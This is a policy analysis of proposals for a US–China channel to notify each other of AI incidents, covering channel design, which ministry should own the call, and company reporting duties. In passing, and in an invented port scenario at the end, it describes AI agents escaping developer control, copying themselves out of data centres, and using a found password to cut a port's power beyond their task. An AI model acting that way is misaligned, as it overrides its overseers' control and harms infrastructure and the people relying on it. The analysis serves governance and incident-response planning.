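The form needs a field for AI, which the sender could answer with yes, suspected, no or unknown. After a "yes" or "suspected", the sender would add the developer's name if possible and say whether copies of the system might be running elsewhere. The receiving office would then send a copy of the form to somebody who knows about AI, which Services Australia did not do at first. Governments have not settled the UN template yet, so they could add this field without reopening a finished text. Thailand's proposed confidentiality mark would also help, because AI companies will share technical details more readily if they know who will see them.

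CERTs would need an AI expert on call, as the nuclear centres would. Small countries may have to share one. Vanuatu's delegate told the UN that the same few officials often have to run the UN directory, the cybercrime network, the links between CERTs and the regional arrangements. An AI specialist attached to the Pacific's network of incident responders could serve several island states.

Urgent messages need an acknowledgement in much less than 24 hours. One hour would be a reasonable target for messages about an AI agent that is still active, if the sender does not mark everything as urgent. Members of the Organization of American States already have a common scale for the severity of cyber incidents, and the Dominican Republic finds it useful for deciding which incidents to deal with first. An AI protocol could use the same scale.

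The rule on attribution should be narrow. Sending a notification would not be an admission of fault, and the receiving government could ask any questions over the link but would make its accusations elsewhere. Britain could accept this because it could still publicly blame another state. Russia would probably want more. The two governments should also agree not to publish a notification without each other's consent, as Washington and Moscow did for their nuclear centres.

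## What a separate AI channel adds and what it duplicates

The United States and China could send many AI warnings over links they already have. Defence officials could handle a warning about a stray drone, and computer emergency response teams (CERTs) could handle one about an AI agent in a hospital network. Other warnings have no obvious recipient, such as one about a model that has copied itself out of an American data centre but has not yet broken into anything. A separate AI channel would at least give American officials a Chinese contact for such warnings.

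### The case for a dedicated channel

Karson and Koh published their recommendations after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, as a preview of a longer study. They find four gaps in the existing links: speed, expertise, protocols (shared definitions and procedures) and resilience (the ability to keep working through a political quarrel).

A new line would not close all four gaps by itself. Much of the delay in calls to Beijing comes from officials waiting for permission, and they could wait just as long with a new line. Karson and Koh want a technically competent civilian agency on the Chinese side, so that notices reach specialists "without first traveling up the political chain". That would save time only if Chinese leaders let the agency read and acknowledge notices without asking first, and they could give the same permission to staff on an existing line.

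The missing definitions are a similar problem, because the two governments have to agree on what counts as an AI incident whichever line they use. A dedicated channel may make this harder to put off. Officials can add a vague AI clause to a cyber agreement and forget about it, but the staff of an AI office will soon ask what to report.

A separate channel would help most by providing expertise. Its staff would know what stolen model weights are and which company to call, and they would learn from every message. An on-call expert could bring much of this knowledge to an existing link, but she would spend most of her time on other work and might never have spoken to her Chinese counterpart.

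A second line adds resilience only if it would stay open during a dispute that closes the first. Karson and Koh expect civilian agencies to be more resilient than military ones during disputes, though Beijing has suspended civilian cooperation too.

Most of the design rules are meant to keep the channel out of politics. It would connect only two governments, to keep out the competing agendas of others, and they would use it voluntarily to share technical facts. Arguments about blame, intelligence exchanges and disputes over AI governance would go elsewhere. The two governments would formally recognise the channel and renew it periodically, and they could let other states join later. These rules make the channel easier to accept, but they also weaken it, because a government with no duty to report can keep quiet about its worst accident.

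Karson and Koh's preview does not describe the three tiers that would govern the channel's use. Since they borrow the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the tiers may run from routine exchanges through formal notices to emergency cooperation, but this is a guess. Emergency cooperation would fit poorly with their rule that the channel is for communication only.

A key worry in Washington is that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally, since neither would then want to use the channel as leverage. They see signs of this in both countries. The Trump administration tightened its oversight after the AI company Anthropic judged its Mythos model too risky for general release. China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside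 earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". But a government that fears AI accidents can still prefer not to tell a rival about its own.

### How the other proposals differ

Ruhl is less insistent on a new line and would also accept an explicit agreement to use the existing hotlines. His two Cold War models, the agreements of 1963 and 1971, match these two options. He adds that a hotline helps only if both sides use it, and he hopes that an AI hotline would get them into the habit of using their other lines too.

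Godek and Elmgren begin with a standing dialogue, in which the two sides would meet to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry and cybersecurity. Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the military talks about safety at sea, because they think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides benefit.

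The reviews are the most useful part of this plan. For example, a month after a notice about an AI agent in a port, the engineers who sent it could meet the engineers who received it and find out which entry on the form had confused the recipients.

| | Karson and Koh | Ruhl | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line for AI notices | A new civilian channel | A new line or the existing hotlines | Procedures to be worked out in a standing dialogue |
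| Military AI | Attacks attributed to a state go elsewhere | Same line as civilian AI | Defence links for AI in the physical world |
| Duty to report | None | Possible, on the model of 1971 | Not settled |
| How staff stay in practice | Regular non-emergency exchanges | A shared habit of using hotlines | Routine information sharing and reviews after incidents |

Karson Elmgren helped write both the first and third plans, so they don't independently support each other. They fit together because one describes a line and the other describes the meetings for maintaining it.

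### The channel announced in September

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced the agreement with China, and the Chinese State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both versions. In each, the sentence on the channel follows a passage on a regular dialogue. The next exchange in that dialogue was to take place "by November 2026" in the White House version and "in November 2026" in the State Council's.

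The texts also differ over "SI incidents" and "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", though the Chinese text does not use it. The difference may never matter, but in ordinary English a superintelligence is a machine far cleverer than people, and an official looking for an excuse could argue that a clumsy agent in a hospital network was not one. The rules should state that the two terms mean the same thing.

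Neither text specifies what would trigger a message, which offices would handle it or what they should do with it. The verb "establish" suggests a new line, though the governments could arguably meet that wording by naming two existing offices.

Treasury Secretary Bessent has given details that do not quite match. He first proposed notices for incidents that threaten national security. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he spoke on CNBC the next day of an "incident line". The line would come first, and protocols would follow so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents.

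By November, Bessent was describing a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taken literally, this leaves out a victim like Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had attacked it. It also leaves out models from third countries. The channel should let governments ask about incidents as well as report those involving their own models.

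The governments have publicly settled little since then. On 17 November EconoTimes still found no details on staffing, thresholds or what should follow an alert. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the leaders' November understanding on military decisions would work. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, carried a caption that still described the channel as agreed and the next talks as due that month.

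One report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site udn, said the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for those talks. By 3 December neither government appears to have announced a result. The officials may have met and said nothing, or postponed the meeting. According to The Korea Times, Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, for the fourth time that year. That meeting would give them another chance to publish some rules.

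### Nuclear accidents and Syrian airspace

Governments have set up special arrangements for one kind of danger before. Two of them show what a general hotline cannot do.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Western Europe learned of the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactivity from outside their plant. Moscow's 23-year-old hotline to Washington did not connect to Sweden, and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents covered weapons rather than reactors.

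Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify other countries "forthwith" if a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could endanger people there. The state can do this directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send measurements, weather data and other details as they become available. Every member names contacts who can receive a notice at any hour.

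The convention also covers accidents at plants that private companies run. An AI agreement most needs this feature because private companies build most of the models. The convention allows but does not require states to send a notice about accidents involving nuclear weapons, so it treats civilian and military accidents differently, as Godek and Elmgren would.

None of this required a new hotline. Governments used an organisation that had existed since 1957 and offices they chose. They added a duty, a threshold and a list of facts to send. In the terms used for AI, the convention looks more like an added protocol than a dedicated channel.

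States do not always keep their commitments to report accidents. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106, but no government reported an accident. French scientists traced it to the area between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied being the source. Governments have no comparable way to detect an AI agent that conceals its activity, so the state responsible would risk less by staying silent.

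The other arrangement was a military line. On 30 September 2015, Russia began bombing in Syria, where an American-led coalition was already flying. On 20 October, the American and Russian defence ministries signed a flight safety memorandum that included a direct line between the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar and Russian officers in Syria. The officers used it routinely to keep their aircraft apart. Presidents could not have done this over their own hotline because they did not know which aircraft would be over a given town on a given evening and had no time to find out.

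The line worked even though Washington had suspended most military cooperation with Russia over Ukraine the year before. In April 2017 Russia announced it was suspending the memorandum after American missiles struck a Syrian air base, but the two sides were soon cooperating under it again. Both had pilots at risk every day, which gave them a reason to keep talking.

The line also failed at a critical moment in September 2016, when coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. According to the investigation by US Central Command, a Russian officer called to stop the attack but waited to speak to his usual contact. That took 27 minutes, and the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes in the meantime. If an AI channel depends on two experts who know and trust each other, the absence of either one may delay a warning.

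A second case is closer to the problem with AI companies. In February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked a post in eastern Syria where American soldiers were stationed. American officers called the Russian military, which said the attackers were not theirs, and American aircraft then bombed the attackers. The Russian officers may have been lying or may not have known, but the line connected the Americans to an army, and the mercenaries worked for a private company. An AI office in Washington could likewise wrongly deny that an agent was American if it answered before the developers had checked their records.

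### What a second channel costs

Each government would need round-the-clock staff and interpreters for a new line, perhaps to handle a few messages a year. Karson and Koh call a notification channel one of the cheapest tools available but give no cost figures. They would limit the expense by relying on the State Department and CAISI, which already have some of the staff and contacts needed.

AI specialists would be harder to find than watch officers. If an American company lost control of a model, the experts who should explain it to Beijing would be the same people helping the company to stop it, and a separate channel would not create more of them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues more broadly that unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".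 If governments will not pay for both, money for a new line could be better spent on those agencies.

A second drawback is overlapping notices. If an American company's AI agent gets into a Chinese bank, the American CERT might send a list of addresses to its Chinese counterpart while the Justice Department tries the cybercrime hotline and the State Department uses the AI channel. Three offices in Beijing would then have separate messages, and the times in them may not match. Karson and Koh would address this by keeping the channel narrow. But one of their examples is a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries, which the CERTs would also be working on.

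Godek and Elmgren draw one clear boundary, around military AI in the physical world. The boundary with cyber incidents is harder to draw because there is more overlap, but the cybersecurity representatives in their proposal could at least negotiate it in the same talks as the AI specialists. Some overlap does no harm. For example, a message on the AI channel could give the CERT's case number and add that the developer has confirmed the agent is its own, which would be new information for the bank's engineers. But if the message only repeats the list of addresses, someone in Beijing has to compare the two lists and learns nothing new.

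An AI channel might also lie idle. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who writes on AI safety for the newsletter ChinaTalk, warns that it could go unanswered, as the defence line did during the balloon incident. Ruhl and the IAPS paper respond that the two sides should use the line in quiet times. They are right, but the line would need a regular source of messages. The Syria line was busy because aircraft flew every day, and the IAEA runs exercises for its convention. The AI channel does not yet have daily operations or exercises to generate messages.

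Reports of past incidents could supply some of that traffic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Each side could, for example, describe a minor intrusion by an AI agent after engineers had fixed the vulnerability. The receiving staff would have to read about a real case and ask questions about it.

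A government with several lines can also pick the one that suits it. It could report a drone's software fault to a civilian AI office that cannot reach the fleet, and later claim to have given warning. A defence ministry could refuse a call on the DTL by saying that AI issues belong on the AI channel, whose staff might then wait for the ministry's opinion.

The proponents only partly solve the problem of governments choosing between channels. Karson and Koh say that the channel should give neither side an unequal advantage, but their voluntary rule makes the problem worse because a government could use another channel without breaking a promise. Godek and Elmgren limit the channel to physical military AI, which closes one loophole. Ruhl's explicit agreement would close more if it named a default line for each kind of incident.

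A new channel also gives each side something else to suspend. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry in September, the first AI dialogue had taken place within the US-China trade consultations. In November Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, and the same ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times expected more tension before the trade truce runs out in January. Trump and Xi still promised more cooperation on AI that week, which is encouraging, but neither had a working channel to suspend. If meetings about the line depend on the trade talks, a dispute over chips could stop both.

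### How much the talks can carry

The people who set up the channel also have to negotiate its rules, and they may have little room to negotiate. Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics for a US–China dialogue on AI safety from 1 to 5 on their value and on the chance of meaningful progress. One group consisted of seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China. The other consisted of six people who worked on AI safety or in unofficial talks between experts.

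Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance: nuclear risk and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The AI safety group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The sample was small, with thirteen people drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, and they rated topics for discussion rather than whether an emergency line would work. The former officials' doubts still carry some weight because they had dealt directly with Chinese officials.

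When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, controls on models to prevent biological attacks, non-state groups, and nuclear risk. Three of these concern threats from outsiders, which neither government has to admit causing. A channel could start with warnings of that sort and take on accidents at the two countries' own companies later. But the best-documented cases of 2026, at Hugging Face and Medicare, were company accidents, so governments that leave those for later may have very little to report at first.

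MacCarthy and Schonander warn against burdening the talks with disputes over chip export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to give up open-source AI. Under their plan, each side would describe how it tests and secures its models without either having to make concessions in return. They note that at the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

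This advice applies to the channel's rules too. Engineers and diplomats could agree on six form fields, two offices and a monthly test in a few meetings. Adding a pause in training or a complaint about copied models would make the negotiation much bigger. Ruhl's proposed notices of major training runs are better left for a later round, since companies on both sides are likely to regard their training plans as commercial secrets.

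Karson and Koh would place the notification channel within the dialogue or alongside it. Placing it alongside is safer, because nobody was responsible for the 2016 cybercrime hotline once the ministers stopped meeting.

### Telling useful redundancy from duplication

Negotiators can put these questions to any proposed second line:

1. Does it reach someone the first line cannot? An AI office that can call developers at night does. An office that forwards every message to the CERT does not.
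2. Would it survive whatever closes the first line? If both lines need the same leader's permission, or both stop when trade talks stop, the second is no backup.
3. Can whoever answers acknowledge the message and pass it on immediately? If the caller has to wait for a particular expert, the line will be slow on the night it matters.
4. Will it carry real cases in ordinary months? If the staff expect only test calls, an extra form on a busier line would probably work better.
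5. Does every kind of incident have a default line? The second line should then be for repeating a message or for use when the first gets no answer.
6. Does the second message carry the first one's reference number and say what has changed? Without that, the receiving government may count one incident as two.
7. Could an added protocol do the same job sooner? For an AI agent inside foreign computers it often could. For a model that has escaped from its developer and not yet attacked anything, Washington and Beijing have no suitable line to add it to.

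## Choosing the ministry that owns the call

The Straits Times reported that Stephen Wu, the investor who asked what the September agreement means by an incident, also wanted to know "who sits at each end" of the channel. Neither government has said. The answer matters more than the choice of equipment, because any secure line can carry a short form, but somebody needs the authority to fill it in, send it and act on the reply. The owner of the call is the ministry or office with the duty to send, receive and answer messages and the authority to speak for its government.

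### What the owner has to be able to do

Suppose an American developer discovers at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that one of its AI agents has been inside a Chinese port's computers since Friday. The US agency responsible for the call needs permission to tell Beijing, and the message would embarrass an American company and show a rival where that company's controls are weak. An official who needs a minister's approval for each such message will wait for it, so the minister has to approve this type of message in advance.

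The ministry that owns the call must also be able to reach the AI developer. Chinese engineers will soon ask which passwords the agent used and whether it has stopped, and only the developer knows. Both the ministry and the developer need someone on duty at all hours, or the warning will be delayed, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach was.

The office in Beijing needs similar authority. If its duty officer can only log the message, the Americans will get confirmation that it arrived, but the port's servers will stay connected.

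The table compares the main candidates on these points, based on their public roles. The entries on night duty are the least certain, because governments rarely publish their rosters.

| Office | Can it send bad news for its government? | Can it reach the developer? | Is somebody on duty at night? | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| State Department | Yes | Only through another agency | Yes | Foreign Ministry |
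| Commerce, with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Technical facts only | Yes, through CAISI | No known duty desk | Cyberspace Administration |
| Treasury | Yes, while its secretary leads the talks | Mostly through other agencies | No known duty desk for AI | He Lifeng's office |
| Pentagon | On military systems | Its own suppliers | Yes | Armed forces |
| CISA, the civilian cyber agency | Technical facts only | Through the companies' security teams | Yes | China's national CERT |
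| White House | Yes | Yes, by asking agencies or chief executives | Yes | The party's foreign affairs office |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | Yes, this is part of its job | Nothing published | None obvious |
| **China** | | | | |
| Foreign Ministry | Yes, with approval from above | Only through another ministry | Yes, at least for consular emergencies | State Department |
| Cyberspace Administration | Technical facts, perhaps more | Yes, as their regulator | Probably | CAISI, CISA |
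| Commerce Ministry and Vice-Premier He Lifeng's office | Yes, through He | Through other ministries | No known duty desk for AI | Treasury |
| Ministry of Public Security | In criminal cases | Yes, with police powers | Yes | Justice Department |
| Armed forces | On military systems, with approval from above | Their own suppliers | Yes | Pentagon |

No office does well on every criterion. The White House comes closest, but its staff change with the president, and Chinese officials might take a call from there to mean the matter was already a crisis. CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration know the developers best, but they don't normally speak to foreign governments.

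Pairing the ministries in the table by name can also lead to the wrong contact. The US Commerce Department houses CAISI, which tests AI models, but China's Commerce Ministry has no comparable role in AI. A message from the US department to the Chinese ministry would reach trade officials, who would have to find someone at the Cyberspace Administration to read it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

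On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. It looks at first like the natural American owner. In Trump's announcement, quoted in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the Force is to "coordinate the Federal Government's engagement" with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others. It also has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role of the federal government, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

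Trump's list of those the Force will deal with does not include foreign governments. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the other members he named are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them works for the State Department, the Treasury or CISA. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, so it could settle a dispute between departments quickly, but it does not need overnight staff to write a report.

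Clayton's other job, overseeing the American intelligence agencies, is a bigger obstacle. Beijing would have trouble believing an innocent explanation from the office that supervises spying on China, and Chinese officials would be reluctant to tell him about a weakness in their own networks. The Force also has a competitive purpose. Clayton said Trump had insisted that it ensure American primacy in AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). That gives his staff a reason to hesitate before warning a competitor about an accident, though it does not prevent a warning.

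The Force could be more useful in deciding which office owns the call than in taking the call itself. Its report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The Force could use that report to name the American office responsible and tell the other departments to send that office what they know.

### Who leads now

Trade officials are in charge for now. On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence, after the trade business. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that this first AI dialogue was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. The Taiwanese news site udn adds that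 He and Bessent chaired the AI session, and that officials were preparing the November session within the same trade mechanism.

Bessent's role goes well beyond trade. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he is the lead American official on relations with China. He, not the defense secretary, told reporters what Trump and Xi had agreed about military AI. In November, his Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the Commerce Department's new limits on Chinese access to AI chips.

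In two earlier sets of AI talks, China's leads came from different departments of its Foreign Ministry. At Geneva in May 2024, Yang Tao, who headed the department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side and brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. For its AI dialogue with Britain, China chose Sun Xiaobo as co-chair. He runs the Foreign Ministry's arms control department and is its coordinator for AI affairs, according to Karson and Koh.

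Beijing has put an Americas specialist, an arms control official and a vice-premier for the economy in charge of talks on much the same subject. It seems to choose whoever is managing relations with Washington at the time. Washington similarly moved the subject from the White House and the State Department to the Treasury when the administration changed. Such changes are normal in a dialogue, where delegates can hand over their files between meetings. They are more disruptive for a crisis link, because its staff must know whom to call at any time, and that should not depend on which minister is in favour.

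### The case for the trade track

Bessent and He can get a decision. Bessent travelled with Trump to the November summit in Shenzhen, and He ranks above the ministers whose help he would need. If a Chinese ministry required its duty officers to get permission before acknowledging American notices, He could probably overrule it, but a department head in the Foreign Ministry could not.

The trade officials also meet often. Trump and Xi agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade, which began operating in late September. The board held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Ten days later, its agriculture group began two days of talks in Beijing on product rules and market access, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). If officials can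 organise farm talks that quickly, they could convene a small AI group to agree on a form and a list of telephone numbers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, cautions that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI.

These meetings went ahead despite that month's dispute over chip exports, so neither side seems to have wanted to lose the trade talks. Attaching an AI line to those talks would give it some protection from such disputes, which a line between two technical agencies might lack.

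### The case against it

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and both governments are still negotiating an extension. China has prolonged its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that this date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal. An emergency line should not depend on economic promises that the two governments renew two months at a time.

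The same officials would also have to handle the next trade dispute. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. He Yadong, the Commerce Ministry spokesman who had announced the AI dialogue in September, replied the next day that China reserved the right to take "necessary measures". If the Treasury had sent a warning about an AI agent that afternoon, the officials receiving it would have been working on their response to the tariff. They might have put the warning aside or wondered what Washington wanted in return.

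The Treasury is also a party to the dispute over AI. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry complained that the Treasury had no factual basis for sanctioning Chinese AI start-ups and their investors over alleged theft of trade secrets, udn reported. Suppose one of those start-ups lost control of an agent that then entered an American hospital's computers. The company would hardly want its logs to go to the department that had sanctioned it, and the Chinese government would probably agree. Bessent has also spoken of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Even if he is right, he would be an awkward person to receive Beijing's admission that one of those models had caused an accident.

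Treasury also lacks technical expertise. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews.com reported. CAISI does much of that testing in Washington, and the Cyberspace Administration runs the security assessments in Beijing. Treasury officials can chair such a discussion, but in an overnight emergency they would have to reach someone else before they could answer a technical question.

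The arrangement depends heavily on two men. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that the presidents don't have to intervene in every dispute. That capacity should also reduce reliance on individual ministers. If Bessent left office, his successor might not inherit the China portfolio, and nobody has publicly named the official who would answer in his place.

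The trade track should therefore sponsor the channel but not run it. He Lifeng and Bessent can get the rules signed and press a ministry that fails to answer, but the daily work belongs in offices that do not also impose sanctions and tariffs.

### Diplomats with technical partners

Karson and Koh instead suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with support from CAISI, and that the Foreign Ministry lead for China, with the relevant departments of the Cyberspace Administration. They offer this as one option among several, and they wrote before the trade officials took over the dialogue.

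The pairing is well suited to delivering bad news. Diplomats are used to giving unwelcome messages, and both ministries can speak for their governments about intentions, which an engineer cannot do. The State Department also runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, whose staff already send preauthorised notices, and it has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with dangers such as AI models with advanced cyber skills. China's Foreign Ministry would still need approval from above for anything unusual. Karson and Koh hope that the Cyberspace Administration's technical staff, who work close to the senior leadership, would shorten the wait.

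Each government would also have a partner that knows the developers. CAISI tests the American laboratories' models and has instructions under the administration's AI Action Plan to set standards for responding to AI incidents. The Cyberspace Administration writes China's AI regulations. Triolo told VOA that the channel's technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies, which would fit this arrangement.

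This arrangement is less convincing at night. The State Department has watch officers, but CAISI has no public duty desk, so the department could send a form at three in the morning and be unable to answer questions about it. CAISI would need a roster of on-call experts and a promise from each laboratory to answer when they call.

The two diplomatic ministries match well, but their technical partners do not. CAISI is a small centre inside a standards institute, and its testing agreements are voluntary. The Cyberspace Administration is a powerful regulator that also oversees censorship. It is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party, and Karson and Koh say it should take part as a state body. This would make the arrangement easier to defend in Congress, though the same officials would read the messages. American companies may still be reluctant to send details of a model's failure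 to an agency that supervises their Chinese competitors.

Karson and Koh mention a version in which the Cyberspace Administration leads for China, which would connect the channel directly to technical experts and remove a handover within the Chinese government. But the State Department would be talking to a regulator about whether an intrusion was hostile, and the regulator would probably have to ask the Foreign Ministry anyway. The first version is better for a channel that may have to carry reassurance as well as addresses and passwords.

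The pairing is also less exposed to trade disputes than the Treasury is. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which publishes the chip controls, and Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have disagreed over how to enforce them. Diplomatic disputes, such as those over Taiwan, could also close the diplomats' line while trade talks continued.

The greatest weakness of giving the call to the State Department and the Foreign Ministry is that neither leads on AI security. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the subject. Its section on the most advanced models gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The copy posted online by the Italian foundation Astrid lists the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only among those they must consult. The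 State Department would have to win a role from departments that outrank it on this subject, and the Foreign Ministry would need to win one from a vice-premier.

There are some signs that Beijing would accept diplomats. The Foreign Ministry announced the new AI dialogue after the May summit, and Xi said then that the two countries should make good use of their "political-diplomatic and military communication channels". He did not mention trade channels, but this is thin evidence because he was speaking about relations in general.

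The two plans can be combined. Bessent and He could sign a one-page agreement that names the State Department and the Foreign Ministry as owners of the line, with CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration as their technical partners. The trade officials would keep the credit for the agreement and could still review it at their regular meetings. The agreement should require the line to stay open even if those meetings stop.

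### The company has to tell its own government

Even a ministry with all these qualities has nothing to send if the developer tells it nothing, so Triolo would settle domestic reporting first.

The United States has parts of such a system. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. But a state emergency office does not communicate with the Chinese government, and 15 days would be far too long to wait while an agent is still active. A 2022 federal law provides for faster reports to CISA, within 72 hours of a serious cyber incident, but it applies to operators of critical infrastructure, who are more likely to be the agent's victims than its developers.

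China's rules look stricter. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours. But these rules, too, are aimed at operators whose own networks are in trouble. If a Chinese developer's agent got into a foreign company's computers while the developer's own network worked normally, the developer might honestly think it had nothing to report.

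Both governments therefore hear more readily from victims than from developers, though often only the developer can say that an intrusion was an accident. Karson and Koh call domestic reporting underdeveloped on both sides. They would start on the channel anyway, since building the channel and improving reporting both take time, and AI may advance too quickly to do one after the other. This is reasonable so long as the governments don't mistake the channel for a working warning system. In its first years, it might be most useful for questions. Beijing could ask whether an unknown AI agent is American, and Washington could then ask its companies.

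Washington could do that without a new law. CAISI could ask each laboratory that has a testing agreement to add a promise to report within hours when its system enters someone else's network or escapes the laboratory's control, and another to keep an engineer on call to answer CAISI's questions. These promises would be voluntary, like the White House accord that several AI companies signed in September, which provides for internal and external reviews of their work. A company facing a lawsuit might break them. Congress could make the promises binding and limit the use of the reports in court, which would give a company's lawyers less reason to delay reporting.

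The company should tell one American office, and that office should work out which other governments need to know. The company may not realise that the hospital whose servers its agent has entered is in another country.

### Signs of a wrong owner

Officials should first check how many people must approve a message. If the trade track owned the channel today, a warning from an American developer could pass through CAISI, the Commerce Department's leadership, the Treasury and the National Security Council before it left Washington. In Beijing it could go from He's office to the Commerce Ministry and then to the Cyberspace Administration. If each of these seven handovers took an hour, a warning about stolen model weights might arrive after the copies had spread. Officials can measure the actual delay by sending a practice notice on a Saturday night and noting when an engineer at the other end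 reads it.

Unequal ranks cause a less obvious failure. A duty officer in Washington will not telephone a vice-premier about a minor intrusion, and the vice-premier's staff will not want to discuss it with a duty officer. The message then goes up the ranks until it reaches someone senior enough to call, and by then the intrusion looks like a crisis. Each side should name a duty officer, a department head and a minister, so that officials can talk to their equals and refer the matter up together if they have to.

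Two ministries may also each expect the other to call. In Washington, the Treasury announced the channel, the State Department has the watch officers, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates contact with the companies. During an incident, each could reasonably assume that one of the others was already talking to Beijing. Negotiators can check for this beforehand by asking each office separately to write down who would send the first message about an AI agent in a Chinese port. If two offices name each other, the channel has no owner yet.

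## Routing one incident that spans several domains

Even if two governments have each made someone responsible for the call, a message can still get lost when the incident involves several ministries. In a hypothetical case, a civilian AI agent from country A disrupts the power controls of a port in country B. The port also supplies electricity to a naval base, so the incident concerns cyber specialists, the navy and whoever deals with AI.

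### An invented incident at a port

A freight company in country A uses the agent to reduce its electricity costs. While looking for cheaper power for the company's refrigerated containers, the agent finds a maintenance password and gets into the port's power controls. At 01:00 it cuts the supply to the quays. The cranes stop, and the naval base switches to its generators. By coincidence, four of country A's warships are on exercise 200 kilometres offshore.

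At 01:20 the port's engineers trace the commands to an address in country A and call country B's CERT. Ten minutes later the base reports the power cut to naval headquarters, where the staff know about the warships but not about the address. The freight company finds out at 02:00 what its agent has done, calls its government, and stops the agent at 02:10. Somebody in country A's government now knows that the incident was an accident. Country B's naval headquarters needs to hear this by 04:00, when the admiral on duty will decide whether to send his ships to sea.

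Each of the four arrangements makes a different mishap more likely that night. The mishaps described below are not predictions.

If links are split by domain, the danger is that nobody calls. The company reports to country A's cyber agency, where the duty officer spends half an hour working through the rules. She decides that anything affecting a naval base is a defence matter and forwards the report to the defence ministry at 02:30. At 03:00 an officer there sees that civilian software got into a civilian port's computers, so he sends the report back. Each office's records now show that the other has the case. At 04:00 the admiral has heard nothing and orders his ships out. The governments first speak at 04:30, when country B's CERT calls to ask about the address.

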